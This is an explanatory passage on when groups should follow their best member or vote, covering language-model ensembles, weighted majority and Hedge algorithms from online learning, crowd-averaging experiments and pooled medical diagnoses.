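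Some of the hardest questions depended on a document the models had not been given, or on a court ruling too recent to be in their training data. On others the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose a specific option that sounded plausible. Manrique and colleagues also found one faulty question, with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Shared errors can therefore come from the test as well as from the models. But there were only five questions that every model got wrong, too few to explain the six-percentage-point gap between the vote and the best model.

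In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026; a different Kim from the 2025 study) examined all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models. A simple majority beat the group's best member in only 9.98% of them. That comparison slightly favours the best member because its top score is partly luck. When Kim picked the best model on one half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 18.7% of groups. In every group, at least one other member correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong, so the group always had the information needed to improve on its best member.

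Unequal competence also helps explain this result. Many of the groups combine a strong model with two much weaker ones, and simple majority can lose in such groups even when errors are independent, as it does with competences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. Kim therefore also compared groups whose members were similarly accurate. The vote gained less when members erred together more often, though the strength of this relationship varied a lot between tests and was weak on hard questions. Kim's main test left out questions on which any model's answer was unreadable, and these tended to be harder. Putting most of them back lowered the share of groups in which the vote won to 8%.

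Another way to use several models is to predict, for each question, which of them will be right. Chen tried four such methods on 15 models. A perfect choice would have raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the best model, but the most successful method gained only about a tenth of that, which could easily have been chance. In one of the four, a language model read each question and a description of every model's strengths, and it picked the best overall model every time, just as the expert rule would.

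#### When a weaker model helps

In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, Ali (2026) developed a way to predict which pairs of models gain from voting together. The weaker member of a pair normally has no influence, but Ali's models answered each question 24 times, so a model could give different answers to the same question. A weaker model that answers consistently can then outweigh a stronger one whose answers vary.

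The prediction starts from two kinds of questions. On some, the stronger model is wrong and the weaker one right, so the weaker model could rescue the pair. On others it is the reverse, and the weaker model could do damage. If the stronger model is right on a share p of questions and the weaker on a share q, the opportunities for damage always exceed those for rescue by exactly p − q. The share of questions open to rescue is

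R = q(1 − p)(1 − c),

where c measures how far the two models' correct answers overlap. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if the weaker model is never right when the stronger one is wrong.

Ali's two most accurate models scored 69.0% and 67.9% on a test of graduate-level questions, with c at 0.66. The weaker model could therefore rescue about 7.2% of questions and damage about 8.3%. When the weaker model had 40% of the total vote, the average pair on this test made 34% of the possible rescues but did only 17% of the possible damage, because models tend to be less consistent when they are wrong. At those rates, this pair should gain about 1.1 percentage points. It gained 1.5, and with equal weights its accuracy rose to 70.8%.

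By the same rates, a weaker model helps if the share of questions it could correct is at least about as large as the gap in accuracy. The weaker model helped in 20 of 45 pairs on the graduate-level test, 11 of 45 on a smaller set of science questions, and only 7 of 45 on investigations of digital evidence, mainly because the models differed more in accuracy.

The weight given to the weaker model's vote also matters. On the digital investigations, the best model was right 31.1% of the time and its partner 22.4%. The pair was right 30.6% of the time with equal weights, but this rose to 32.7% when the partner's vote counted for between a twelfth and a sixth as much as the best model's. That gain came from only two questions. The graduate-level test provides better evidence, since Ali chose weights on some questions and tested them on others. On average, pairs gained half a percentage point with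 the chosen weights and lost 0.8 points with equal ones.

These results are compatible with Kim's. A vote can beat the best model if the others are nearly as good and make different mistakes. Most combinations do not meet that condition, and those that do usually gain only a point or two.

### An expert beside a crowd that shares errors

If all members are equally competent and share errors to the same degree, simple majority is still the best rule in the one-factor model. Shared errors make it less accurate, but they give the group no reason to prefer one member's vote to another's. Weighted majority becomes harder to use, because the group has to know which members err together as well as how often each is right. The expert rule is unaffected by errors that the other members share, so it becomes more accurate relative to the other two rules.

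A crowd that is less accurate than the expert can still improve the group's decisions. Suppose the expert is right 85% of the time, the majority of an unlimited crowd with a = 0.7 and r = 0.3 is right 83% of the time, and the expert's errors are independent of the crowd's. The size of the crowd's majority is informative. A narrow majority is hardly better than a coin toss, even among millions of voters, while a lopsided one usually means that the question was easy. The group does best to follow the expert unless more than about 72% of the crowd disagree. With this policy it is right 90% of the time, five points more than under the expert rule.

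The expert may, however, have the same blind spot as the crowd, perhaps because they learned from the same textbooks. In the one-factor model, the expert's score then also depends on U. If it depends on U as strongly as everyone else's score does, the expert is still right 85% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the crowd's majority is wrong. Even the best way of combining expert and crowd is now right only 86.5% of the time. The expert rule is therefore close to the best available, but only because the crowd has lost most of its ability to correct the expert.

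Shared errors also make agreement between the expert and the crowd's majority weaker evidence that they are right. When the two agree, they are wrong 3.5% of the time if their errors are independent and 8.3% of the time if they share the blind spot. A group that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the risk of error by more than half.

Shared errors can also hide the fact that another member is more competent than the presumed expert. Kim and colleagues used accurate language models to mark other models' answers. The markers overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and they underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong. A group that lets its presumed expert judge everyone else's record may therefore never find out that it is following the wrong person.

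## Learning whom to trust from a track record

A group can discover that it is following the wrong person if it learns the right answer after each decision. It can then keep score for each adviser and shift its trust as the scores change. Computer scientists call this problem "prediction with expert advice" and use "expert" for any adviser, good or bad. In each round, every expert gives an opinion, the group decides, and then the group learns the right answer.

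The theory assumes very little else. An expert's competence may change from day to day, experts may share errors, and the truth may even respond to the group's earlier decisions. No method can guarantee the group high accuracy, because all the experts may be useless. The group instead aims for low regret, where regret is how many more mistakes it makes than the single expert who turns out to be best.

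Simple majority can't guarantee low regret. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) points out that most of the experts may be wrong every day. Following whoever has the best record so far can fail too. Suppose ten doctors start with equal records, and in each round only the doctor the group follows makes a mistake. The group then switches to a doctor with a better record, who makes the next mistake. After 100 rounds the group has made 100 mistakes, while each doctor has made only ten.

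### Halving and weighted majority

The easiest case is one in which some expert never errs, although the group doesn't know who. The *halving algorithm* has two steps:

1. Follow the majority of the experts who have made no mistakes so far.
2. When the truth comes out, drop every expert who was wrong.

Whenever the group makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining experts were wrong and are removed. With n experts, this can happen at most log₂ n times before only the perfect expert remains. The group therefore makes at most six mistakes with 100 experts, and at most 19 with a million.

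If no expert is perfect, halving eventually drops everyone. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, solved this problem by reducing an expert's influence after a mistake instead of removing it:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Choose the option whose supporters have more total weight.
3. When the truth comes out, multiply the weight of every expert who was wrong by 1 − ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and ½.
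4. Return to step 2 with the new weights.

Each round is a weighted majority vote, but the weights change from one round to the next. The table follows three doctors, A, B and C, through five patients with ε = ½, so that each mistake halves a doctor's weight:

| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Votes for "present" | Votes for "absent" | Decision | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | A (total 1) | B, C (total 2) | absent | present |
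| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | B (0.5) | A, C (1.5) | absent | absent |
| 3 | 1, 0.25, 0.5 | A (1) | B, C (0.75) | present | present |
| 4 | 1, 0.125, 0.25 | B, C (0.375) | A (1) | absent | present |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 | A (0.5) | B, C (0.375) | present | present |

The group errs twice, in rounds 1 and 4. Doctor A errs once, C three times and B four times, and a simple majority would have erred three times. From round 3 on, A has more weight than B and C combined, so the group in effect follows the expert rule. Halving would have dropped B and C after the first patient and A after the fourth, leaving no doctor to follow.

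### Why the number of mistakes has a limit

The proof, in the form given by Arora and colleagues, follows the total weight of all the experts. It starts at n. When the group errs, the experts who were wrong hold at least half of the total, and their weight shrinks by the factor 1 − ε. The total therefore shrinks by at least the factor 1 − ε/2. After M mistakes by the group,

total weight ≤ n · (1 − ε/2)^M.

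The best expert, who has made m mistakes, still has a weight of (1 − ε)^m. The total can't be smaller than that, so

(1 − ε)^m ≤ n · (1 − ε/2)^M.

Taking logarithms, and using the facts that −ln(1 − ε/2) is at least ε/2 and that −ln(1 − ε) is at most ε + ε² when ε is no more than ½, gives

M ≤ 2(1 + ε)m + (2 ln n)/ε.

With 100 experts, the best of whom makes 50 mistakes, the limit is lowest, at about 161, when ε is about 0.30. Littlestone and Warmuth's original formula, which doesn't use the two approximations, gives a limit of about 135 for the same case.

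The limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so it is more useful to the group when there are more of them. If the best expert makes the 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, that expert is right 95% of the time and the group is right at least 83.9% of the time. If the 50 mistakes come in 200 cases, the limit of 161 mistakes for the group is worse than the 100 it could expect from tossing a coin. For the three doctors above, the formula allows seven mistakes in five rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

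The best ε also depends on m, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose the group sets ε at 0.30 and the best expert makes 500 mistakes instead of 50. The limit is then 1,331, compared with 1,192 with an ε of about 0.10. A poor guess therefore weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it useless.

The proof doesn't require errors to be independent. In the earlier example, the senior doctor is right 80% of the time, and the four juniors all repeat one radiologist's report, which is right 60% of the time. If the panel uses log-odds weights that ignore the copying, its accuracy stays at 60% indefinitely. With the weighted majority algorithm and ε = 0.3, the senior outweighs all four juniors once each junior has made four more mistakes than the senior, which takes 20 cases on average. The algorithm uses only each doctor's record of mistakes, so the panel doesn't need to know that the juniors are copying.

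### Randomised weighted majority and Hedge

The weighted majority algorithm makes at most a little more than twice as many mistakes as the best expert, and no deterministic method can remove the factor of two. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives a simple example. One expert always says "present" and another always says "absent". An opponent who knows the group's deterministic method can predict each decision and make the other option the right one, so the group is wrong in every round. Exactly one of the two experts is right in each round, so the better one is wrong in at most half of the rounds.

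A guarantee for every possible sequence has to cover opponents who react to what a group has done before, as spammers and rival traders do, even though medical diagnosis has no such opponent.

A group can avoid the factor of two by making its decisions unpredictable. In the *randomised weighted majority algorithm*, the group updates the weights as before, but follows one expert picked at random, with probability equal to that expert's share of the total weight. If experts with three quarters of the weight say "present", the group chooses "present" with probability ¾.

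Let F be the share of the weight held by experts who turn out to be wrong in a given round. The group errs with probability F, and the total weight shrinks by exactly the factor 1 − εF. Comparing the total with the best expert's weight, as before, shows that the expected number of mistakes is at most

(1 + ε)m + (ln n)/ε.

For 100 experts and 50 mistakes this is about 80, half the deterministic figure. The difference comes from close votes, where the weight splits almost evenly. If the slightly heavier side is wrong, a deterministic group is certain to be wrong, while a randomised group is wrong only about half the time.

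Randomising improves the guarantee but doesn't help on every sequence. With the five patients above, a randomised group would make 2.5 mistakes on average, more than the two that the deterministic group made. The limit of 80 also applies only to the average number of mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth show that a group is unlikely to far exceed it if the group makes a fresh random draw each time and nobody can tailor the cases to its draws. The chance of more than 120 mistakes is then below about one in 800. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, list reasons to prefer deterministic methods, including that their guarantees hold with certainty. A hospital might also struggle to explain to a patient why it used a random draw to choose a diagnosis.

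Some groups can have the better guarantee without drawing lots. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, describe a gambler who lets several friends place bets on horse races on the gambler's behalf, and who wants to do almost as well as if the luckiest friend had handled all the money. The gambler can split each stake between them. Freund and Schapire's method, *Hedge*, works as follows:

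1. Give the experts starting weights.
2. Divide the stake between them in proportion to their weights.
3. When the result is known, score each expert's loss on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by β^loss, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

A loss of 1 multiplies an expert's weight by β, and a loss of ½ multiplies it by √β. The group's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. If the best expert's total loss is at most L, the group's total loss exceeds it by no more than √(2L ln n) + ln n. With n = 100 experts and L = 50, the group's total loss is at most about 76. A medical panel can use the same idea if it reports a probability of disease instead of a verdict. Methods of this kind are called *multiplicative weights* methods.

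Starting weights let a group use what it already believes about its members. With unequal starting weights, ln n in the guarantees above becomes the logarithm of the total starting weight divided by the best expert's starting weight. Suppose a group of 100 gives half of the starting weight to one senior member and divides the rest equally, with ε still at 0.30. If the senior member turns out to be the best, the randomised limit falls from 80 mistakes to 67. If somebody else is the best, it rises only to 83. A group inclined towards the expert rule can therefore start close to it and lose little if it picks the wrong expert.

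### How low regret can go

If the group knows there will be T rounds and sets ε to √(ln n / T), the randomised method's expected regret is at most 2√(T ln n). The upper limit on expected regret per round therefore falls as T grows. With 100 experts, it is 13.6 percentage points for 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points for 10,000. The number of experts matters much less, since going from 100 to 10,000 experts would multiply these figures by only 1.4.

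Mathematicians have long known that no method can improve on this rate of growth, but finding the exact optimum has taken much longer. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, recount that Thomas Cover solved the problem for two experts in the 1960s, and that the solution for three took another fifty years. They solved it for five. Their version is a game that ends with a small fixed probability after each round, in which an opponent decides which experts are right. The table gives the group's regret in very long games of this kind, scaled to an average length of 10,000 rounds:

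| Experts | Lowest regret any method can guarantee | Known guarantee for exponential weights (a form of Hedge) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.4 | 58.9 |
| 3 | 47.1 | 74.1 |
| 4 | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 89.7 |
| 6 | between 61.5 and 70.6 | 94.7 |

With two experts, the best strategy is to follow the trailing expert with probability ½e^(−√2·d/100), where d is the other's lead. The group should follow the trailing expert a quarter of the time when the lead is 50, and 12% of the time when it is 100. The theory therefore supports deferring to the expert with the better record, but only gradually, as the lead grows.

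The opponent's best strategy keeps the experts' records close together. With up to four experts, the opponent ranks them by record and tosses a coin to decide whether those in odd or even positions are right. Researchers had conjectured that this pattern, called COMB, was best for any number of experts. With five, however, the opponent does better by setting the first- and third-ranked experts against the other three. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, prove that with six or more no fixed pattern of ranks is always best, because the best choice also depends on the gaps between the experts' records.

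They also show that, as the number of experts n grows, the lowest possible regret in this game approaches √(π ln n / 8) times the square root of the average number of rounds. For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this gives a regret of about 134 mistakes, or 1.3 percentage points per round. For the small groups in the table, the optimal method would make at most 34 fewer mistakes in 10,000 rounds than the guarantee for exponential weights allows, so a group loses little by using exponential weights, which is simpler.

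### The best expert or the best combination

Low regret means the group is nearly as accurate as its best single expert, who may be much less accurate than the group could be. Suppose three doctors err independently and are each right 70% of the time. A simple majority is right 78.4% of the time. But under the weighted majority algorithm with ε = 0.3, a doctor who has made two fewer mistakes than each of the others outvotes the other two combined, since 2 × 0.7² is less than 1. Such leads often arise by luck, and while one lasts, the panel follows that doctor and is right only 70% of the time.

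When accuracy stays the same, a longer track record widens the ratio between weights under the weighted majority algorithm, but not under log-odds weighting. Suppose one doctor has been right in 90 of 100 cases and another in 60. Log-odds weighting gives the first doctor 5.4 times the weight of the second. The weighted majority algorithm with ε = 0.3, which cuts a doctor's weight by 30% after each mistake, gives the first about 44,000 times as much. If both doctors continue at the same rate for another 100 cases, the log-odds ratio is still 5.4, but the weighted majority ratio rises to about two billion.

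A log-odds weight measures how much evidence a member's vote provides about the case at hand, while a multiplicative weight measures how plausible it is that this expert is the one to follow. Suppose the group believes that only one of its experts is worth following, that this expert is right with probability p, and that the others' votes add nothing. By Bayes' rule, each mistake then multiplies the odds that an expert is the one to follow, relative to an expert who was correct, by (1 − p)/p. This is the weighted majority algorithm with 1 − ε = (1 − p)/p. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) proves a general version of this result for experts who state probabilities.

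Freund and Schapire use both kinds of weight in the same paper. Besides Hedge, it introduces AdaBoost, a method for combining many crude prediction rules into an accurate one. AdaBoost trains the rules one after another, each time putting more emphasis on the cases that earlier rules got wrong. In the final vote, each rule's weight is the log-odds of its accuracy, measured with the same emphasis on cases that was used to train it. The combination can be far more accurate than any rule in it.

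#### Treating voting rules as experts

The proof doesn't require the experts to be people, and Littlestone and Warmuth had pools of prediction algorithms in mind. A group can therefore treat whole voting rules as experts. A panel of five doctors has 81 weighted majority rules, ignoring ties and counting rules separately when they assign the same weights to different members. Five of these rules follow a single doctor, one is simple majority, and the other 75 lie in between. After each case, the panel can work out what each rule would have decided and update that rule's weight.

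This adds few mistakes to the panel's guaranteed limit, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. For the panel of two seniors at 0.9 and three juniors at 0.6, the best rule errs about 730 times in 10,000 cases and the best doctor about 1,000 times. With ε chosen well, a randomised panel that learns among all 81 rules can expect at most about 843 mistakes. Over 1,000 cases the limit is about 109, which is no better than the best doctor's 100, so the guarantee is useful only with a long record. Larger panels are also harder to compute for, because a panel of nine has tens of billions of weighted majority rules, too many to score after each case.

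Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, avoid this problem by estimating each expert's competence and using the estimates to work out the best committee. In their first method, committee members have equal votes. The group starts with everyone and calculates a margin of error around each estimate. When the margins show that one expert is clearly worse than another, the group checks whether it would do better without that expert and any weaker ones, and drops them if so. In the second method, everyone keeps a vote, but the votes are weighted. The group adds the margin of error to each estimate, calculates the best weights for these optimistic estimates, and repeats this after every case. With two options, those weights are the log-odds.

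Liu and Etesami measure regret against the best committee or the best weights. With N experts and a smallest gap in competence of g between any two of them, regret grows no faster than N ln T / g² for the first method and √(N T ln T) for the second. They tested both on language models. On mathematics problems, the second method reached 92.7% accuracy with nine models, compared with 60.4% for a general-purpose search method. On common-sense questions, the first method settled on three of five models and reached 81.0%, compared with 66.4% for another general-purpose search method. These figures show that exploiting the structure of voting helps, but not how much the committees gained over the best single model.

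The stronger guarantee requires stronger assumptions. Liu and Etesami assume that each expert's competence is stable, and they calculate a committee's accuracy as if errors were independent. They argue that their guarantees still hold when errors are correlated, because their methods use only individual competences. But for that same reason, a group using these methods will settle on the committee that would be best if errors were independent. The example of the senior doctor and the four juniors who repeat one report shows how bad that committee can be. Learning among the 81 rules avoids this problem because the panel scores each rule on the decisions it would have produced.

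### When the truth arrives late or not at all

All these guarantees assume that the group learns the truth after every round, but often it learns the truth after only one of its two possible decisions. A panel that says "present" and operates finds out whether the disease was there, but if it says "absent" and sends the patient home, it may never know. Researchers call this "apple tasting", because one learns how an apple tastes only by biting into it. Chase and Mehalel give the example of a spam filter, whose users seldom look at the messages it has hidden.

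Suppose one expert is perfect. If many of the remaining experts say "present", the group should agree, because it will either be right or be able to drop all of them. If only a few say "present", testing them eliminates few experts, so the group does better to say "absent" and record which experts it ignored. Once it has ignored the same expert about √T times, it should test that expert by agreeing. Chase and Mehalel use exponential weights to cover the cases in between.

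They show that when there are at least as many experts as rounds, the best deterministic method makes √(T(m + ln n)) mistakes, up to a constant factor. With 1,000 experts, one of them perfect, and 1,000 rounds, the formula gives 83, whereas halving with full feedback makes at most nine mistakes. Randomising reduces the number of mistakes to m plus a term of the order of √(T ln n), a bigger improvement than it brings with full feedback.

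When everyone votes on a yes-or-no question and the truth comes out, a group can score every vote. But if it can consult only one expert per case, it sees only the result of the advice it followed. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) have the group occasionally try experts it doesn't favour. When an expert errs, the group divides the loss by its probability of choosing that expert, so that rarely consulted experts get a fair score on average.

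According to *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015), the lowest possible regret under these conditions grows like √(nT), compared with √(T ln n) when the group sees how every expert did. The number of experts therefore matters much more. With 100 experts, the group needs about 22 times as many rounds to reach the same regret per round, ignoring constant factors.

Learning whom to trust is also harder when results arrive late. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, 2025) studies a learner who chooses among K actions and sees only the result of the chosen action, after a delay. Regret grows no faster than √(KT ln P) + √(D ln P), where P is the number of strategies being compared and D is the sum of all the delays. If there are two actions and every result arrives 50 rounds late, the second term is five times the first. A hospital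 that learns only years later whether a diagnosis was right may therefore have to judge thousands of cases before its records are much use.

### When the best expert changes

The weighted majority algorithm reacts slowly when an expert's accuracy changes. Suppose doctor B makes 50 mistakes while doctor A makes none. If A then gets every case wrong and B gets every case right, the group keeps following A until A has also made 50 mistakes.

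Littlestone and Warmuth proposed that the group stop reducing an expert's weight once it has become a small enough share of the total. If B's share can't fall below 5% and each mistake halves a weight, the group switches to B after at most five mistakes. In *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998), Herbster and Warmuth developed the *fixed-share* method, in which every expert gives up a small fixed fraction of their weight after each round, which the others share. Someone who has done badly for years therefore keeps enough weight to recover quickly.

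The group can now compare itself with the best sequence of experts instead of the best single one. If that sequence has k changes of expert and a total loss of L, Herbster and Warmuth limit the group's extra loss to the order of k ln n + k ln(L/k), however many rounds there are. Each change adds about as much to this limit as finding the best single expert did. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) uses the same kind of benchmark and gives a fast way to calculate the best sequence afterwards for any permitted number of changes. If no changes are permitted, the group's extra loss relative to this benchmark is ordinary regret.

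Sharing weight is a disadvantage when the best expert stays the same, because the group always gives some of its trust to people who have done worse. The group has to decide how much change to expect, and it can only partly work this out from its records.

### Rare decisions with grave stakes

A group with low regret may still make many mistakes while it learns, and even one could be disastrous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most regret guarantees assume the learner can recover from every error. Regret per round can fall towards zero while total regret grows without limit. If a method adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster to each decision, its regret per round looks negligible, but over 1,000 decisions the chance of disaster is 63%.

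In this model, a learner decides one case after another and may ask a mentor, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI system. The learner is judged by its probability of getting through all the cases without a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding one in each case. It never sees these probabilities and learns only from what the mentor would do.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, a learner who asks for help in only a vanishing share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. They then show that the problem is solvable if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and if what is safe in one case is nearly as safe in similar ones. Under these assumptions, the learner's total regret compared with the mentor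 and the share of cases in which it asks for help both approach zero as the number of cases grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) summarises the basic idea as following the usual algorithm in familiar situations and asking for help in unfamiliar ones.

This approach takes the mentor as given. It guarantees that the learner will be nearly as safe as the mentor, so a reckless mentor produces a reckless learner. When grave decisions are rare, a group has few results to judge a mentor by, and a good record on routine cases doesn't guarantee good decisions in grave ones. The record is even less informative if advisers misreport their opinions to be given more weight.

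## Crowd averages against the best individual in experiments and forecasting

A crowd's "best member" can mean the person who turned out to be the most accurate, or the person who had the best record when the group had to decide whom to follow. Regret, for example, measures a group's performance against that of the best expert in hindsight. But a group can only follow someone it can identify in advance, and that person is often much less accurate than the one who turns out to be best. Many disputes about whether crowds beat experts come from confusing these two comparisons.

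Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, give an example from the *Wall Street Journal*, which surveys about 50 economists every six months. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of them in the second half of 2005, but for the first half of 2006 Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

Luck also makes the best member look better in hindsight than they are, as it did with the top scorer among the hospital's ten doctors. Beating that member is therefore a stricter test than a crowd needs to pass. A crowd that fails it may have lost to someone nobody could have picked in advance.

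### Why an average beats most of its members

Most experiments on crowds ask for a number rather than a yes-or-no vote, so the group's answer is the average of its members' estimates. Suppose two people guess how many will attend a film, and 100 people come. If the guesses are 110 and 80, their average is 95, which is closer than either guess. If the guesses are 110 and 120, their average is 115. This is off by 15, the same as the average error of the two guesses, while the better guess is off by only 10.

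Averaging helps in the first case because the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, which researchers call "bracketing". The error of the average guess is never larger than the average error of the individual guesses, and it is smaller whenever some guesses bracket the truth. Whether the average also beats the best individual depends on how much bracketing there is and how much more accurate that individual is than the others.

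Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about a committee of five people who forecast film attendance. The best forecaster missed by 10 people on average, and the others by 20, 30, 40 and 50. When asked how far off the average of all five forecasts would be, 67 of the adults said 30, which is the worst possible result and occurs only if all five forecasters always err in the same direction.

Suppose instead that each forecaster always misses by exactly their usual amount but is equally likely to guess too high or too low, independently of the others. Going through all 32 combinations gives these average errors:

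| Whose forecast the committee uses | Average error |
|---|---|
| A member picked at random | 30 |
| All five, averaged | 12.25 |
| The best three, averaged | 10 |
| The best two, averaged | 10 |
| The best one | 10 |

If the committee knows who the best forecaster is, following that person is slightly better than averaging all five forecasts. But the committee may pick the wrong person. If its wrong picks are equally likely to be any of the other four, following its pick beats the average only if it identifies the best forecaster more than 91% of the time. Even if its wrong picks are always the second-best forecaster, it has to be right more than 77% of the time.

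Misranking forecasters does less harm when the committee picks a small group than when it picks one person. If it wants the best three but includes the fourth-best forecaster instead of the third, the average error rises from 10 to 13.3. If it wants only the best forecaster but picks the fourth-best, the error rises from 10 to 40.

### Choosing a few people by their record

Mannes and colleagues tested this idea on two sets of data. The first combined 40 datasets from laboratory studies, in which nearly 1,400 people made 31,700 estimates of things such as temperatures, distances and prices. The second contained about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators, made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009.

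For each question, the researchers ranked people only by their earlier results. They then compared the top-ranked person's estimate, the average of the top two to ten, and the average of everyone. The table gives each method's error as a fraction of the average person's error, so lower is better. The small-group figures are averages over all sizes from two to ten.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
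|---|---|---|
| Best person on the previous question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best person on the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Small group, chosen on the previous question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small group, chosen on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The person with the best record was more accurate than an average member but less accurate than the average of everyone's estimates. Averaging everyone's estimates beat the person with the best whole record in 27 of 40 laboratory datasets and for all six economic indicators. Averaging reduced error less among the economists, probably because they rely on the same data and so tend to err in the same direction.

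Small groups clearly beat the top-ranked person. Their advantage over the whole crowd was smaller and depended on how much the researchers knew about past performance. When they knew only how people had done on the previous laboratory question, a group needed five people to match the whole crowd, and no group size beat it. With the whole record, a group of two matched the crowd and a group of seven beat it. Among the economists, the average of the three who had done best on the previous forecast was enough to beat the average of the whole panel.

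These sizes are known only in hindsight. A company choosing between three, five and seven economists in advance could have picked the wrong number, although most small groups did about as well as the whole crowd or better. The figures come from the 2012 version of a paper published in 2014 as *The wisdom of select crowds*.

#### How people choose when they can

Mannes and colleagues also paid 80 students to choose among the forecasts of 11 real economists over 24 periods. The students saw how accurate each economist had been, but not the new forecasts. Half of the students could choose either one economist or the average of all 11, and they chose one economist 80% of the time. The other half could also average any group they liked. They chose a small group 59% of the time, all 11 economists 28% of the time and a single economist 13% of the time.

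The students' preference for a single expert therefore depended largely on the options they had. Many were willing to rely on several economists once they could leave out those with the worst records.

People who already have an opinion find averaging harder. In an earlier experiment by Soll and Larrick, people could revise their estimates after seeing someone else's. They kept their own estimate 36% of the time, switched to the other person's 10% of the time, and settled near the midpoint only 17.5% of the time.

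Without a track record, groups rely on weaker signs of competence, such as how confident someone sounds or how much they talk. Mannes and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people can often identify the better members of a group, but not the best one. This is enough for choosing a small group, but not for the expert rule, which requires identifying the single best member.

### Majority votes and members who are equally good

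Groups can average numerical estimates, but they usually vote when choosing between options. Hastie and Kameda (2005), in *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, compared nine decision rules in simulations, scoring each by how well it served the group. Majority voting and plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority, did about as well as averaging every member's rating of every option, which takes much more effort. An experiment with people broadly confirmed the simulation results.

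These results are little evidence for or against the expert rule because all the members were equally good at the task, as the Cognition and Culture blog post *Long live the majority* (2006) points out. The post adds that even when expertise varies, working out who is best may be so hard for a group that majority voting still does better.

### Pooled diagnoses

Researchers have also studied group decisions in medicine, where competence varies. In 2016 Ralf Kurvers and colleagues used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer that more than 140 doctors had made separately. The researchers used a computer to combine the diagnoses into group decisions and compared each group with its most accurate member.

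Groups of doctors tended to beat their best member when the doctors were similarly accurate, but not when their accuracy differed widely. This held whether the group followed the majority or its most confident member. *Diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, concluded that accuracy should be a key criterion for deciding which doctors to put together, for example when two radiologists independently read the same mammogram.

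A simple calculation gives an idea of how similar the doctors need to be. In a group of three, a majority vote changes the best doctor's decision only when both colleagues disagree with it. Suppose the best doctor is right 80% of the time and errors are independent:

| Accuracy of each colleague | Best doctor's errors corrected | Best doctor's right answers overturned | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
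| 75% | 11.3% of cases | 5.0% of cases | 86.3% |
| 67% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| 60% | 7.2% | 12.8% | 74.4% |

The two colleagues can therefore be up to 13 percentage points less accurate than the best doctor before the vote becomes less accurate than that doctor alone. If the best doctor is right 70% of the time, the gap can be only about ten points. Shared errors change these limits, so a hospital can't calculate them from accuracy alone.

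*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018) found the same pattern for X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine. Pooled readings beat the average reader, but they beat the best reader only when readers were similarly accurate. The paper therefore recommends pooling when a hospital doesn't know how accurate its readers are.

In some studies the crowd beat even the best individual. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, pooled radiologists' independent decisions on whether to recall patients after a mammogram. Compared with individual decisions, pooled decisions led to the recall of more patients with cancer and fewer without it. According to the paper's subtitle, the collective outperformed the best radiologist. *Making better decisions in groups* (2017) cites similar results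 for dermatologists, but advises that in many cases groups should give more weight to their more reliable members.

#### Specialists and other experts one can identify in advance

Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, used online cases that doctors and medical students had solved separately. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, and groups of nine were right 85.6% of the time. Groups of non-specialists also beat individual specialists on cases from the specialists' own field, even though a medical speciality is a sign of competence that a patient can see before the diagnosis.

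This comparison is more useful to a patient than a comparison with the doctor who did best in hindsight, because patients can choose to see a specialist. It doesn't show that non-specialists should replace specialists, since the study didn't compare non-specialists with groups of specialists. Online cases also present the relevant facts in writing, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to find them.

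The cases were open-ended, so two doctors could give entirely different diagnoses, and the researchers had to combine ranked lists instead of counting votes for two options. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (2023) describes one method, which gives one point for a doctor's first diagnosis, half a point for the second and a third of a point for the third. The diagnosis with the most points from the whole group is ranked first.

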